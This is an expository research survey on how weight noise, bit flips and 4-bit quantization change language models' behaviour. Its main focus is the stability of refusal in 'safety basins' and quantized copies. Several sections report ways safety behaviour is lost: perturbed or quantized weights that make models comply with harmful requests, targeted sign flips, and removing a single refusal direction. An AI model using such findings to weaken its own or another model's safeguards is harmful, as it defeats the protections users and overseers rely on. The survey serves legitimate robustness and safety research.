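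ε₁x₁ + ε₂x₂ + … + εₙxₙ

Each term is as likely to be negative as positive, so the terms largely cancel. For independent errors, the average square of the sum equals the sum of the average squares. If the errors have a typical size of σ and the inputs a typical size of x, that sum is nσ²x², and its square root gives the typical error:

random error ≈ σx√n

Now suppose that each ε has the same sign as the input it multiplies. No terms cancel, and the errors add up to

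aligned error ≈ σxn

The aligned error is √n times larger than the random error, although each weight moves by the same amount in both cases. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, √n is 64. With inputs of size 1 and weight errors of 0.001, the random error is 0.064 and the aligned error is about 4.1.

The random error is small compared with the output. If a layer has n inputs of typical size x and weights of typical size w, and the products of the weights and inputs have mixed signs, the size of the output is about wx√n. Noise that is 1% of the size of the weights then makes the output wrong by about 1%, however many inputs the layer has.

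The same arithmetic applies to a change in all d weights of a network. The length of the change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each weight, so noise of size σ on every weight has a length of σ√d. According to the gradient estimate, the most damaging small change of that length follows the gradient, and it raises the loss by about √d times as much as a typical random change raises or lowers it. For 7 billion weights, √d is about 84,000.

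### The safety basin

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how weight noise affects refusal in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights, from the Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna families. For each model they drew a random direction and scaled it layer by layer, so that at a noise level of 0.1 the change to each layer had a norm one tenth that of the layer's weights. They moved the weights along this direction in steps and gave the model 80 harmful requests at each step. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list of typical refusals.

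Refusal stayed as reliable as before near the original weights, but collapsed almost all at once beyond a certain distance from them. Peng and colleagues called the region of stable refusal a "safety basin" and found one in all four models. The basin was wider in a 13-billion-weight Llama-2 than in the 7-billion-weight version.

A model can fail to refuse without giving harmful help. At a noise level of 0.5, Llama-2 produced strings of unrelated words, which counted as failures to refuse. At intermediate levels, the model did comply with harmful requests. When Peng and colleagues moved the weights 0.25 in one direction, the model still solved a word problem about a company's spending but also began a tutorial on making computer viruses. At 0.25 in the opposite direction, it refused the virus request but got confused by the word problem. These are single examples, but the first is consistent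 with the perplexity measurements, which showed that Llama-2's text remained fluent up to a level of about 0.4, including at levels where it had stopped refusing.

The basin also depends on the prompt, so measuring it under one prompt is a poor guide to how the same weights will behave under another. Peng and colleagues scored how well refusal survives noise, out of a maximum of 100. For one version of Mistral, the score fell from 74 to 21 when they removed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. In one Vicuna model without a system prompt, a little noise made refusal more reliable.

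### Basins for other skills

Peng and colleagues concluded that only safety had a basin, because Llama-2's scores on three MMLU subjects changed gradually along the same kind of path. But in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025), Chen, Wei and colleagues (not the team that studied bit flips in GPT-2) found basins for all four abilities they tested: general knowledge (MMLU), maths word problems (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval) and responding to harmful requests (AdvBench). They used chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-weight Mistral.

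Chen and colleagues added noise of the same absolute size to every weight. In Qwen2.5-7B, refusal stayed perfect up to a noise size of 0.001. The maths score of 84% and the MMLU score of 76% did not change up to 0.0015, about a tenth of the example weight of 0.0156 used earlier. The programming score was less stable, falling from 88% to 80% at 0.003, 45% at 0.005 and zero at 0.006. These figures come from one random direction, but Chen and colleagues report that other directions gave nearly identical results.

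In the Llama and Qwen models, the basin for refusal was about as wide as the one for general knowledge, and the basin for programming was narrower. In the Mistral model, the basin for refusal was much narrower than the one for general knowledge. Whether noise first degrades a model's values or its skills therefore seems to vary between models. Three models that handle images as well as text also had basins, which were widest for reading text in pictures and narrower for complex reasoning and for refusing harmful requests.

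Larger models had wider basins. Chen and colleagues compared six sizes of Qwen2.5. In the smallest, with 0.5 billion weights, scores declined smoothly without a flat region. The 32-billion-weight model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-weight model's. They used the same absolute noise for every model, so some of the difference may come from the typical size of the weights. Peng and colleagues adjusted for weight size and also found a wider basin in the larger model, but they compared only two model sizes.

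A random sample of directions is enough to estimate what share of them are harmless, as in an opinion poll, even though a space of 7 billion dimensions has too many directions to test them all. If only 90% of directions were harmless, the chance that 51 random ones would all be harmless would be below half a percent, regardless of the number of dimensions. Chen and colleagues used a method of this kind to put a lower bound on the share of directions in which noise left Qwen2.5-7B's refusal score exactly unchanged. They were 99% confident that the share was over 90% at a noise size of 0.01, and over 65% at 0.02.

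Those noise sizes are hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' other results. Refusal along the path described above stayed perfect only up to 0.001, and programming had failed completely at 0.006. They also give the width of the same model's refusal basin as 0.003 in one place and 0.03 in another. The 0.003 figure fits best with the rest of the paper, because it corresponds to a length of 0.003 × √(7 billion), or 251, which is the basin radius they state. There is good evidence that most random directions are harmless near the original weights, but the exact distance over which this holds is uncertain.

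The bound also applies only to random directions. Chen and colleagues searched for the worst direction by adjusting a change of fixed length until it did as much damage as possible. In all three models, every ability they tested had collapsed along that direction at the smallest step they measured. This is unsurprising given the factor of 84,000 between the worst direction and a random one. That difference also helps explain how a model can tolerate noise on all its weights and still fail after a single well-chosen bit flip.

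Fine-tuning usually falls between these extremes, since its direction is neither random nor the worst possible. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the safety basin is long in the direction from an unaligned model to its aligned version and narrow in the direction of harmful fine-tuning. They attribute the harm to changes at right angles to the alignment direction. That can't be the whole explanation, because their random directions were also within half a degree of a right angle to it, and Peng and colleagues found random changes harmless. The harmful directions must have something more specific in common.

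### How much a wide basin guarantees

Chen and colleagues also used a theorem to connect noise tolerance with worst-case damage. It comes from randomized smoothing, a method that researchers first developed to protect classifiers against altered inputs. Let p be a model's average score when its weights have random noise of size σ, and let D be the length of some further change to the weights. Then

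noisy score after the change ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a random number from the standard bell curve is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the reverse calculation.

The proof compares two distributions of noisy models, one centred on the original weights and one on the changed weights. If the distance D between the centres is small compared with σ, the distributions overlap so much that their average scores cannot differ much. The average score falls most when a flat boundary at right angles to the change separates models with perfect scores from models that score zero, and the formula gives the average score in that case.

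The theorem applies to any network, provided the score is between 0 and 1 and the noise on each weight is independent, Gaussian and of the same size. The main restriction is that its guarantee covers only the average score of noisy copies, not the score of the model without noise. An operator who wanted the guarantee would therefore have to add noise while running the model.

For Qwen2.5-7B's refusal, Chen and colleagues give a p of at least 0.9 at a σ of 0.003. The theorem then guarantees a refusal score of at least 61% after a change of length 0.003, but only 2% after a change of length 0.01. Real changes are much longer. One ordinary fine-tuning run moved the weights by 3.14, and even flipping the sign of a single weight of 0.0156 is a change of length 0.031, so the theorem cannot rule out a collapse after one sign flip. Galil and colleagues did reduce a language model's maths score to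 zero with two targeted sign flips, though random ones did little.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that normal fine-tuning lies far outside the guaranteed region. They argue that harmless fine-tuning should do no more damage than random noise of the same length, because its purpose is to improve the model. This is a conjecture, and their results support it only for some data. Their example of harmless fine-tuning was an official version of Qwen2.5-7B that its developers had fine-tuned further. The basin for refusal was about as wide along the direction from the original model to that version as along a random direction. The basin was narrower when Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the model themselves on Alpaca, a common set of example instructions.

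### Why scores stay flat and then fall

Peng and colleagues saw MMLU scores change gradually, while Chen and colleagues saw them stay flat and then collapse. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the scoring method. They marked the model's written answers right or wrong, but say that Peng and colleagues used likelihoods, the probabilities the model assigned to given answers. When Chen and colleagues scored Qwen2.5-7B by likelihood, the flat region disappeared and the curve became smooth.

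The margin explains much of this. In the earlier example, "Paris" led "Lyon" by 3.1, which made it 22 times as probable. If noise reduces the margin to 2.1, "Paris" is only about 8 times as probable, but a model that always picks the top token still writes "Paris". The likelihood score therefore drops as soon as the margin shrinks, while the result of a pass/fail test stays the same until the margin falls below zero.

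Long answers make the edge steeper. Suppose that an answer has 200 tokens, each with a margin of 3.1, and that any wrong token spoils it. Noise shifts each margin by a random amount of typical size s, and for simplicity the shifts are independent. The chance that one token changes is Φ(−3.1/s), so the chance that the whole answer survives is

(1 − Φ(−3.1/s))²⁰⁰

With an s of 0.75, the answer survives 99.6% of the time. Doubling s to 1.5 reduces that to about 2%. The score can therefore collapse suddenly even when each margin declines smoothly.

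Noise harms real answers less than this calculation suggests, because different wordings can be equally good. Chen and colleagues asked noisy copies of Qwen2.5-7B for help hacking a government database. The copies always picked the most likely token, so only the weight noise could change the output. All of them refused, though their wording varied and one went on to offer security advice instead.

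Whether performance degrades gracefully under random noise therefore depends on the measure. Likelihood falls gradually, as the connectionists would have expected. On completed tasks, a large model loses almost nothing at first, then fails over a fairly short range of noise. Pass/fail tests alone give an operator little warning, since a model near the edge of its basin can score the same as an undamaged one. Perplexity should show the accumulating noise earlier if the operator compares it with the original value. Checking only that the text is fluent is not enough, as Llama-2's virus tutorial showed.

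### Larger models and longer training

Developers train models on ever more text, which seems to make the weights more sensitive to noise, even if making the models larger has the opposite effect. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, trained small models of 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens and then added noise to the weights. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models that had trained for longer. Training also improves the model before any noise is added, so the perplexity after noise at first fell as training lengthened. Past a certain point it rose again, and that point came sooner with larger noise.

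Fine-tuning OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, produced a similar pattern. After fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several tests than the version trained on 2.3 trillion. OLMo-7B showed no such harm up to 3 trillion tokens.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that sensitivity to noise depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers normally lower it towards the end of training. Rofin and colleagues added noise to the weights of five language models, saved at different stages of training, and measured how much the predictions changed. Sensitivity rose during training in all five. In SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of the run, sensitivity stayed flat until the rate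 began to fall and then rose sharply. According to Rofin and colleagues, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, found that errors from rounding the weights also increase when the learning rate falls.

The timing suggests that lowering the learning rate causes the sensitivity, but Rofin and colleagues say they cannot claim causality. Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in every run, so the final rate cannot explain why their longer runs produced more sensitive models. However, longer runs also take more steps at low learning rates, which might increase sensitivity, so these results don't establish the cause either.

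Chen and colleagues report the reverse trend, with the basin widening throughout the training of a model with 127 million weights. The disagreement may come partly from different definitions of width. Springer and colleagues observed that early in training, a noisy model's absolute scores can improve even while the gap between it and the noise-free model grows.

Size and training length are also hard to separate in the Qwen2.5 comparison. If the developers trained all six sizes on similar amounts of text, as is common within a model family, the smallest model had 64 times as much text per weight as the 32-billion-weight one. Some of its sensitivity might then come from long training relative to its size. A fair test would vary size and training text independently and apply noise in proportion to the weights. Until someone runs this test on large models, it is reasonable to expect size to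 help, but not to assume that a large model with very long training has a wide basin.

### Training with noise

Developers can also widen a basin deliberately. At each training step, they add fresh noise to a copy of the weights, compute the gradient for the noisy copy, and use it to update the clean weights. Averaging the earlier expansion of the loss over random noise explains why this works. The gradient term cancels, because positive and negative errors are equally likely, which leaves

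average noisy loss ≈ L + ½σ² × (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_d)

where L is the loss without noise and each h is the curvature for one weight. Training on the noisy loss therefore favours weights around which the loss curves little.

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2-sized models with 127 million weights in this way, using noise of size 0.01. They compared this with ordinary training and with sharpness-aware minimization, a method that computes each update at nearby weights chosen to have a high loss. The table shows their results converted to perplexity.

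| Noise added after training | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware minimization | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1 | 21.8 | 22.4 |
| 0.010 | 22.9 | 22.6 | 22.9 |
| 0.020 | 39.6 | 27.7 | 24.3 |
| 0.035 | 1,652 | 150 | 33.8 |

When tested without noise, the model trained with noise had about 6% higher perplexity than the ordinary model, but at the highest noise level its perplexity was almost fifty times lower. In a longer run, the gap without noise shrank to about 3%. The noise-trained model also lost less of its original ability when Chen and colleagues fine-tuned it on other text. It is not known whether the same trade-off holds for models with billions of weights, and training against random noise may not protect against weight changes in the most damaging directions.

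Analog chips are the main practical reason to train with noise. *Analog AI*, a background article on training for such chips, explains that accuracy drops significantly when engineers copy an ordinary network onto analog hardware without retraining it. The hardware adds errors to the activations as well as the weights, because the circuits that convert signals between digital and analog form have limited precision.

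In *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) adapted two language models, Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B, to run on noisy analog hardware. The adapted models performed about as well there as digital versions with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, while unadapted models did not reach that level. As a by-product, the adapted models also worked on low-precision digital chips.

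Most tests of this kind have used small models. The language models in earlier analog studies had 1 to 3 billion weights, according to *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026). In *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, Li, Wu and Chen (2026) tested models as large as Llama-3-8B, using a method that needs less computation. They left the original weights fixed on the noisy analog hardware and trained only a small set of additional weights to adapt the model to new tasks and to the hardware's errors. Combined with a technique that reduces errors in the inputs, this improved the model's predictions on new text across several noise settings.

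Analog noise seems to do the most harm in a different part of the network than single bit flips do. Rahman and Qian, in *Attention Under Attack*, found that the layers that compute the numbers used by attention were most sensitive to analog noise, whereas Huang and colleagues had found the down-projection most sensitive to single flips. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also concentrate on attention in *ABNAT*, which combines training under noise with attention distillation, a technique that trains one network to reproduce another's attention patterns.

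## Rounding weights to fewer bits

Most chat models that run on laptops and phones are 4-bit copies, often made by someone other than the developer. A 4-bit copy is about a quarter the size of the BF16 original. The rounding errors are fixed once the copy is made, so an operator gets one particular set of errors rather than an average over many.

### The grid and its step

The allowed values usually form an evenly spaced grid. If Δ is the step between neighbouring values, the simplest method stores the whole number

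q = round(w/Δ)

and the network computes with Δ × q in place of w. With a step of 0.01, the weight 0.0156 becomes 0.02, an error of 0.0044.

Engineers usually model the error as a random number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −Δ/2 and Δ/2. Its average is zero. Its variance, the average of the squared error e², is

(1/Δ) × ∫ e² de = Δ²/12

where the integral runs from −Δ/2 to Δ/2. The typical error is the square root of this, or about 0.29Δ. Removing one bit roughly doubles the step and so quadruples the variance.

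The step size depends on the range between the smallest and largest weights. A 4-bit grid has 16 values, so it covers that range in 15 steps. In a group of 64 normally distributed weights, the range is typically about 4.7 standard deviations. The step is then 0.31 standard deviations and the typical error 0.09, or 9% of the typical weight. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) measured errors of 9.3% and 9.4% in two chat models rounded in groups of 64. Those errors are well under half the size of the random noise that led one of Peng and colleagues' models to start a virus tutorial. An 8-bit grid has 255 steps, so its errors are 17 times smaller.

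Smaller groups allow finer steps but need more scales. In Kaya's main format, each group of 64 weights stores a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset, which together add half a bit per weight. With groups of 32, they add one bit per weight.

If a whole table of weights shares one scale, a single large weight can make rounding much less precise for all the others. Suppose a 4-bit grid runs from −7Δ to 7Δ, where Δ is the step between values. If the largest weight in the table is 1, the step is 0.143 and a weight of 0.0156 rounds to zero. If that weight is instead in a small group with its own scale and a largest weight of 0.05, the step is 0.0071 and the weight rounds to 0.0143.

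Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, tested how the number of weights sharing a scale changes the effect of rounding on Laya, a network with 421 million weights that reads a text and a question and picks one of several listed answers. They rounded the weights in its main layers to 4 bits and counted how many of 1,494 decisions changed. With one scale for each table of weights, 76% changed and accuracy fell from 87% to 25%. With one scale for the weights behind each output, 9.6% changed, and with one for every 32 weights, 5.5% changed.

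Rounding the activations as well can cause the same problem. When Khan and Tiwari rounded both weights and activations to 8 bits, 30% of the decisions changed, but leaving one type of layer unrounded reduced that to 3%. They suspect that outlier channels stretched the rounding grid in those layers, though they did not inspect the activations.

Most engineers consider 4 bits a good compromise. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) note in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* that language models usually collapse at 2 bits.

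### From a small error to a changed decision

Each output of a layer adds up the rounding errors of many weights. A sum of many independent errors roughly follows a bell curve, even if each error is uniform. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) uses the same approximation for rounding the numbers that attention saves. The formula used earlier for weight noise therefore also applies to rounding. A decision with margin m changes with probability Φ(−m/σ), where σ is the typical size of the disturbance to the margin. If σ is 0.5, the probability is 16% for a margin of 0.5 and 48% for a margin of 0.02.

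This formula can be very accurate. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) tests it against about 200,000 token choices by two language models with 4-bit weights and activations. With σ fitted to the data, the predicted share of changed tokens differed from the actual share by an average of 0.1 percentage points in one model and 0.8 in the other.

*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) covers 30 combinations of rounding method and reward model, a network that scores a chatbot's answers. In every combination, at least 89% of the changed decisions had a margin below 2σ. The formula was less accurate for some chat models acting as judges. For a 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would change, but 37.6% did, because even decisions with margins of 3σ to 5σ sometimes changed.

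Rounding also mostly changed answers about which the original model was less confident. For one of the two models in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), the original gave its top answer a probability below 70% on only 16% of the questions, but those questions accounted for 86 to 100% of the changed decisions, depending on the format. One 4-bit version still changed 11 of the 18,125 answers in which the original had been at least 90% confident.

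The number of changed decisions therefore depends on the questions as well as on the rounding. If f is the density of margins just above zero, adding up the formula over all questions gives

share of decisions that change ≈ 0.4 × f × σ

as long as σ is small. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) also identifies this density as the deciding quantity. Khan and Tiwari's results show how much it can vary. On questions like those in Laya's training data, only 4% of margins were below 1, and 4-bit rounding in groups of 32 changed 4.3% of decisions. On questions from public benchmarks, 59% of margins were below 1, and the same rounding changed 21.4%.

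Most of these changes don't show up in accuracy. Of the 171 benchmark answers that changed, 52 went from right to wrong, 48 went from wrong to right, and the other 71 went from one wrong answer to another. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) describes the same rough balance between losses and gains in much larger language models. Wrong answers are less common than right ones, but they tend to have smaller margins, so a larger share of them change and the gains nearly offset the losses.

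Different rounding methods also tend to do the most damage on the same inputs. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, compared 50 pairs of 3- and 4-bit methods on models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Across texts, the errors of the two methods in each pair had an average correlation of 0.82. Much of an input's sensitivity to rounding thus seems to come from the original model rather than the rounding method.

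### Do margins shrink or shift?

Pure noise would raise some margins and lower others. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) proposed a different account after studying 16 language models, which Khan and Tiwari summarize as

margin after rounding ≈ c × margin before + b

with c usually below 1, so that margins shrink in proportion to their size. Shrinkage alone can't change a decision, because 0.8 times a positive margin is still positive. It moves decisions closer to a tie, where a negative b or some noise can reverse them.

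Khan and Tiwari fitted this line to Laya's decisions. The table gives the results for groups of 32, except at 8 bits, where they used one scale per output. Scatter is the typical distance between a margin and the fitted line.

| Bits per weight | Slope c | Offset b | Scatter | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.00 | −0.02 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| 6 | 0.99 | +0.04 | 0.43 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 1.01 | −0.10 | 0.74 | 2.9% |
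| 4 | 1.01 | −0.43 | 1.30 | 5.4% |
| 3 | 0.95 | −1.23 | 2.47 | 15.3% |

Rounding shifted Laya's margins down by a similar amount whatever their size, and the scatter grew with every bit removed. At 4 bits the scatter was three times as large as the shift, so noise probably caused most of the damage.

Some of the shift may come from noise. Many of Laya's questions have up to twelve possible answers, and the margin compares the original choice with whichever other answer scores highest after rounding. Noise raises some scores and lowers others, but the highest-scoring alternative is likely to be one whose score it raised. The average margin therefore falls even if the noise favours no particular answer.

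Laya is also much smaller than most language models and does not generate text, so its results and those of Wu and colleagues could both be right for the models each group studied.

The effect of rounding on refusals depends on whether it adds noise to the model's scores or shifts them. Let d be a model's score for refusing a request minus its score for complying. Noise in d changes some decisions in each direction, and the changes roughly cancel if equally many prompts lie just above and just below d = 0. A shift in d moves the refusal rate in one direction. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* adds that refusals should fail more abruptly if a single layer decides them, because their margins are then close together. Kaya reports that Razan and Shivam (2026) compared real 4-bit errors with random weight noise and found that the noise model underpredicted how many first-token refusal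 decisions would change.

### Real and artificial rounding errors

Rounding could change a model's refusal rate in two ways. Any errors as large as those from rounding might shift the rate in the same direction, for instance because refusals are easier to disrupt than the model's other behaviors. Alternatively, the shift might depend on the exact pattern of the rounding errors. Kaya's experiment distinguishes between these possibilities by adding errors of the same size but a different pattern to the weights.

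Kaya tested three chat models (Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B) in two settings each. In the first, the model had to continue a reply that had already begun to comply with a harmful request. In the second, the model wrote the whole reply to an adversarial prompt designed to get around refusals. Another language model judged whether each reply fulfilled the request. Kaya specified the main tests before collecting the data.

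Every version of a model received the same prompts, so each rounded copy's reply could be paired with the original's reply to the same prompt. If rounding had no overall effect, about as many replies should change from refusal to compliance as from compliance to refusal. Kaya measures the effect as the difference between those two counts, divided by the number of prompts.

An 8-bit copy of each model served as a baseline. Each copy had almost the same perplexity as its original, but at most 35% of its replies in the first setting matched the original's word for word. The judge's verdict changed on 3 to 10% of prompts, but the changes went both ways, and compliance rates moved by no more than 1.2 percentage points, which is compatible with no effect. Running the original twice gave identical text, so the small rounding errors must have caused the differences. A single reply that changes from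 refusal to compliance is therefore little evidence that rounding has weakened a model's values.

Rounding to 4 bits did change two of the models, in opposite directions. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 held-out adversarial prompts at full precision and 34.8% after rounding. It stopped complying with 54 prompts and started complying with 13, a split that would occur by chance less than once in a million tries. Qwen2.5-3B did not change significantly on those prompts, but in the first setting it continued harmful replies in 24.2% of 562 cases, up from 18.0% before rounding.

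Qwen3-4B had no significant change in either setting. In a preliminary run with 200 adversarial prompts, its 4-bit copy complied 10 points more often than the original. With the 400 new prompts, the difference was 3.8 points, which was not significant after Kaya corrected for the number of tests. A smaller study could easily have reported the 10-point difference as a finding.

The Llama copy refused 15.2% of harmless requests written in the style of the adversarial prompts, up from 9.5%, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. Its refusals of plainly worded safe requests hardly changed. Kaya did not plan this comparison in advance, so this result is less certain than the main one.

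Kaya then built the artificial errors. If W is the original weights and E is the real rounding error, the mirrored version is W − E, which moves every weight by the same amount in the opposite direction. The shuffled versions swap errors between weights in the same group of 64, which keeps the errors' sizes and signs but changes which weights they apply to. The Gaussian versions use random noise with the same overall size as E in each row of weights. The table shows the change in compliance, in percentage points, in the setting where each model had shifted.

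| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit error | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirrored | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three draws | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian, three draws | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Average of the six random draws | +0.4 | −1.1 |

The effects of the random errors averaged close to zero, as expected if most random directions within the basin don't change a model's average refusal rate. The mirrored error shifted each model in the opposite direction from the real one, though neither mirrored result was significant on its own. A general weakness in the model would have shifted all the versions in the same direction, so Kaya concludes that the direction of each shift depends on the specific rounding error.

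The real rounding error might just be an unlucky random draw, so this does not prove that rounding errors are a different kind of disturbance from random noise. Single random draws changed Llama's result by up to 7 points. The six draws have a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the real error's −10.3 is only about 1.8 standard deviations from their average. For Qwen2.5-3B the figure is about 2.8, which is more unusual. Kaya's statistical intervals account for the choice of prompts but not for the small number of random draws, and Kaya acknowledges that six draws give only a rough idea of the range. The practical result for an operator is the same either way, because the copy's errors are fixed and do not average out.

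Other 4-bit formats support this reading, because they affected the same models differently. AWQ, which uses sample text to decide how to round, raised Qwen2.5-3B's compliance by 4.8 points but had no significant effect on Llama. Q4_K_M, a popular format from the program llama.cpp, did not significantly shift either model. Kaya also measured movement along a direction in the activations that other researchers had linked to refusal. The real errors moved both models along it as expected, but some versions whose behaviour had not changed also moved along it.

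The experiment covers only three small models from two companies, and Kaya ran the full set of artificial errors on just two of them. Kaya tested Qwen3-4B with four artificial errors in the first setting, and it stayed within 1.1 points of the original each time. The models always picked the most likely token, whereas deployed chatbots usually sample at random, and replies stopped after 128 tokens. The size of the Qwen2.5-3B effect depends heavily on who labels the replies. It was 19.4 points by Kaya's own blind labels, with an interval from 6 to 33. These labels differed from the automatic judge's because the judge tended to miss replies that ended just as they began to comply. No human checked the Llama result, though a second automatic judge also found a drop.

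### Refusal can shift before perplexity does

Kaya also scaled the real error to half and to twice its size. Perplexity in the table measures how well each version predicts the original model's replies to 200 harmless prompts.

| Size of the error | Llama perplexity | Llama compliance | Qwen2.5 perplexity | Qwen2.5 compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | +0.5% | −5.8 points | +3.4% | +2.7 points |
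| Real | +3.9% | −10.3 points | +15% | +6.2 points |
| Double | +25% | −17.8 points | +135% | +10.7 points |

At half the real error, Llama already complied 5.8 points less often, while its perplexity rose by only half a percent. Kaya thinks an ordinary perplexity check would probably miss such a small rise.

As rounding becomes finer, the change in perplexity shrinks much faster than the change in refusal rate, and the earlier expansion of the loss explains why. The original model predicts its own replies about as well as any nearby set of weights could, so the loss has almost no slope there and its increase grows with the square of the rounding error. Halving the error should cut that increase to a quarter, and in Qwen2.5-3B it fell from 0.144 to 0.033. There is no reason to expect the refusal rate to be at a minimum or maximum, so it can have a nonzero slope, in which case half the error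 causes about half the shift. The half-size errors are artificial, however, and no standard rounding method produces them.

Comparing formats leads to the same conclusion. Of the usable formats, MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, raised perplexity the most in all three models. It did not change Qwen2.5-3B's behaviour in the first setting, but it reduced Llama's compliance with adversarial prompts by 16 points.

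Rounding the saved attention numbers instead of the weights can have a similar effect. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou report in *The Channel Geometry of Refusal* that Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals this way, while its perplexity rose by only 3%.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested the assumption that a quantized model that still writes well is still safe. The audit covers 51 versions of six models with up to about 7 billion weights. Kadadekar measured quality by checking each version's answers for coherence and comparing them with reference texts, and measured refusal with plainly harmful requests.

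In nine versions, quality stayed within 2 points of the baseline or improved, but the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points. In a tenth, quality fell by 2.1 points and the refusal rate by 11. Seven of the nine were made with AWQ or GPTQ, which both use sample text to guide rounding, although the audit included only eleven versions made with these methods. The largest drop in refusal was in a GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B, whose refusal rate fell by 68 points while its quality score rose by 8.5.

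Rounding should not make a model that much better at writing, so the quality score may be too crude to trust, or something besides the weights, such as the software or the prompt format, may have differed between the versions. The large losses of refusal do not depend on one labelling method. The largest changes measured with Kadadekar's main AI judge were 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ. A second judge's labels for 11,470 answers matched the first's on 90% of them and changed none of the ten cases.

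For some models, the versions with higher quality refused more, and for others they refused less. Kadadekar compared 36 pairs of quality and safety measures, and the direction of the relationship differed between models for every pair. With six models, unrelated measures would usually give mixed directions too, so this mainly shows that there was no dependable link. The ten cases are stronger evidence, because a quality check alone would probably have approved each of those copies.

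### Why the audits disagree

Other audits found smaller effects or effects in the opposite direction. Kaya, Prasad and Pal (2026) found that some models refused more after rounding, and Kharinaev and colleagues (2025) found that no rounding method was consistently the safest across 66 rounded models.

Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, tested Qwen3-4B at full precision and in two 4-bit versions. The full-precision model complied with 44 of 300 unsafe requests. The number rose to 57 for a plain 4-bit copy and fell to 33 for an AWQ copy, but differences of this size could be due to chance. The plain copy also complied with 54% of deceptive requests, compared with 43% at full precision, and this increase is less likely to be due to chance.

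Incoherent text can make a model look less safe than it is. Agnihotri and colleagues also tested Qwen3-1.7B, whose measured compliance with unsafe requests rose from 57% to 78% in the plain 4-bit copy. The share of replies repetitive enough to count as incoherent rose from 3% to 42%, and the programming score fell from 41% to 9%. The judge may have counted some of the incoherent replies as compliance. Any ordinary quality test would have shown that the copy was badly degraded.

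Even the same model quantized with the same method can give conflicting results. Kadadekar's AWQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B refused harmful requests 23 points less often than the baseline, whereas Kaya's AWQ copy showed no significant change on adversarial prompts. With GPTQ, Kadadekar's copy refused 21 points less often, while Kaya's complied 5 points less often. The different prompts may fully explain the conflict. The copies probably differed too, because the errors from AWQ and GPTQ depend on the sample text and settings. An audit of one copy is therefore a poor guide to another copy with the same label.

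The studies agree more closely about 8-bit weights. In Kaya's experiment, no 8-bit copy's compliance rate changed significantly after correction, and in Kadadekar's audit, refusal changed by at most 2.6 points in the four 8-bit copies. The 4-bit format Q4_K_M also had little effect in both studies, changing refusal by at most 2.7 points across Kadadekar's six copies, so 4-bit rounding can leave refusal largely intact. Neither study found a property of the weights that reliably predicted which copies would change.

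## Where trained-in values sit, and whether damage could reverse them

The case for graceful degradation depends on a network spreading each thing it learns over many weights. If values are stored this way, random damage should weaken them gradually, and damage to any one small part of the network should not remove them all. Researchers have tested this mainly on refusal. Several groups found that refusal depends heavily on a narrow part of the network, while others found that it has more than one source.

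### One direction in the activations

A direction is a list of numbers r, as long as a layer's list of activations x and scaled so that its squares add up to 1. The sum

r₁x₁ + r₂x₂ + … + rₙxₙ

measures how far the activations point that way. One such number can track a single feature of a text, such as whether its tone is positive or negative.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) identified a direction in the activations that controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. The models stopped refusing harmful requests when this direction was removed, and refused harmless ones when extra activation was added along it. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga might be dangerous.

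In some models, the system prompt also held back harmful answers. After the direction was permanently removed, Llama-2-70B complied with 63% of harmful test requests when it had no system prompt, but only 4% when it had its usual one. For Qwen-72B, the system prompt made almost no difference.

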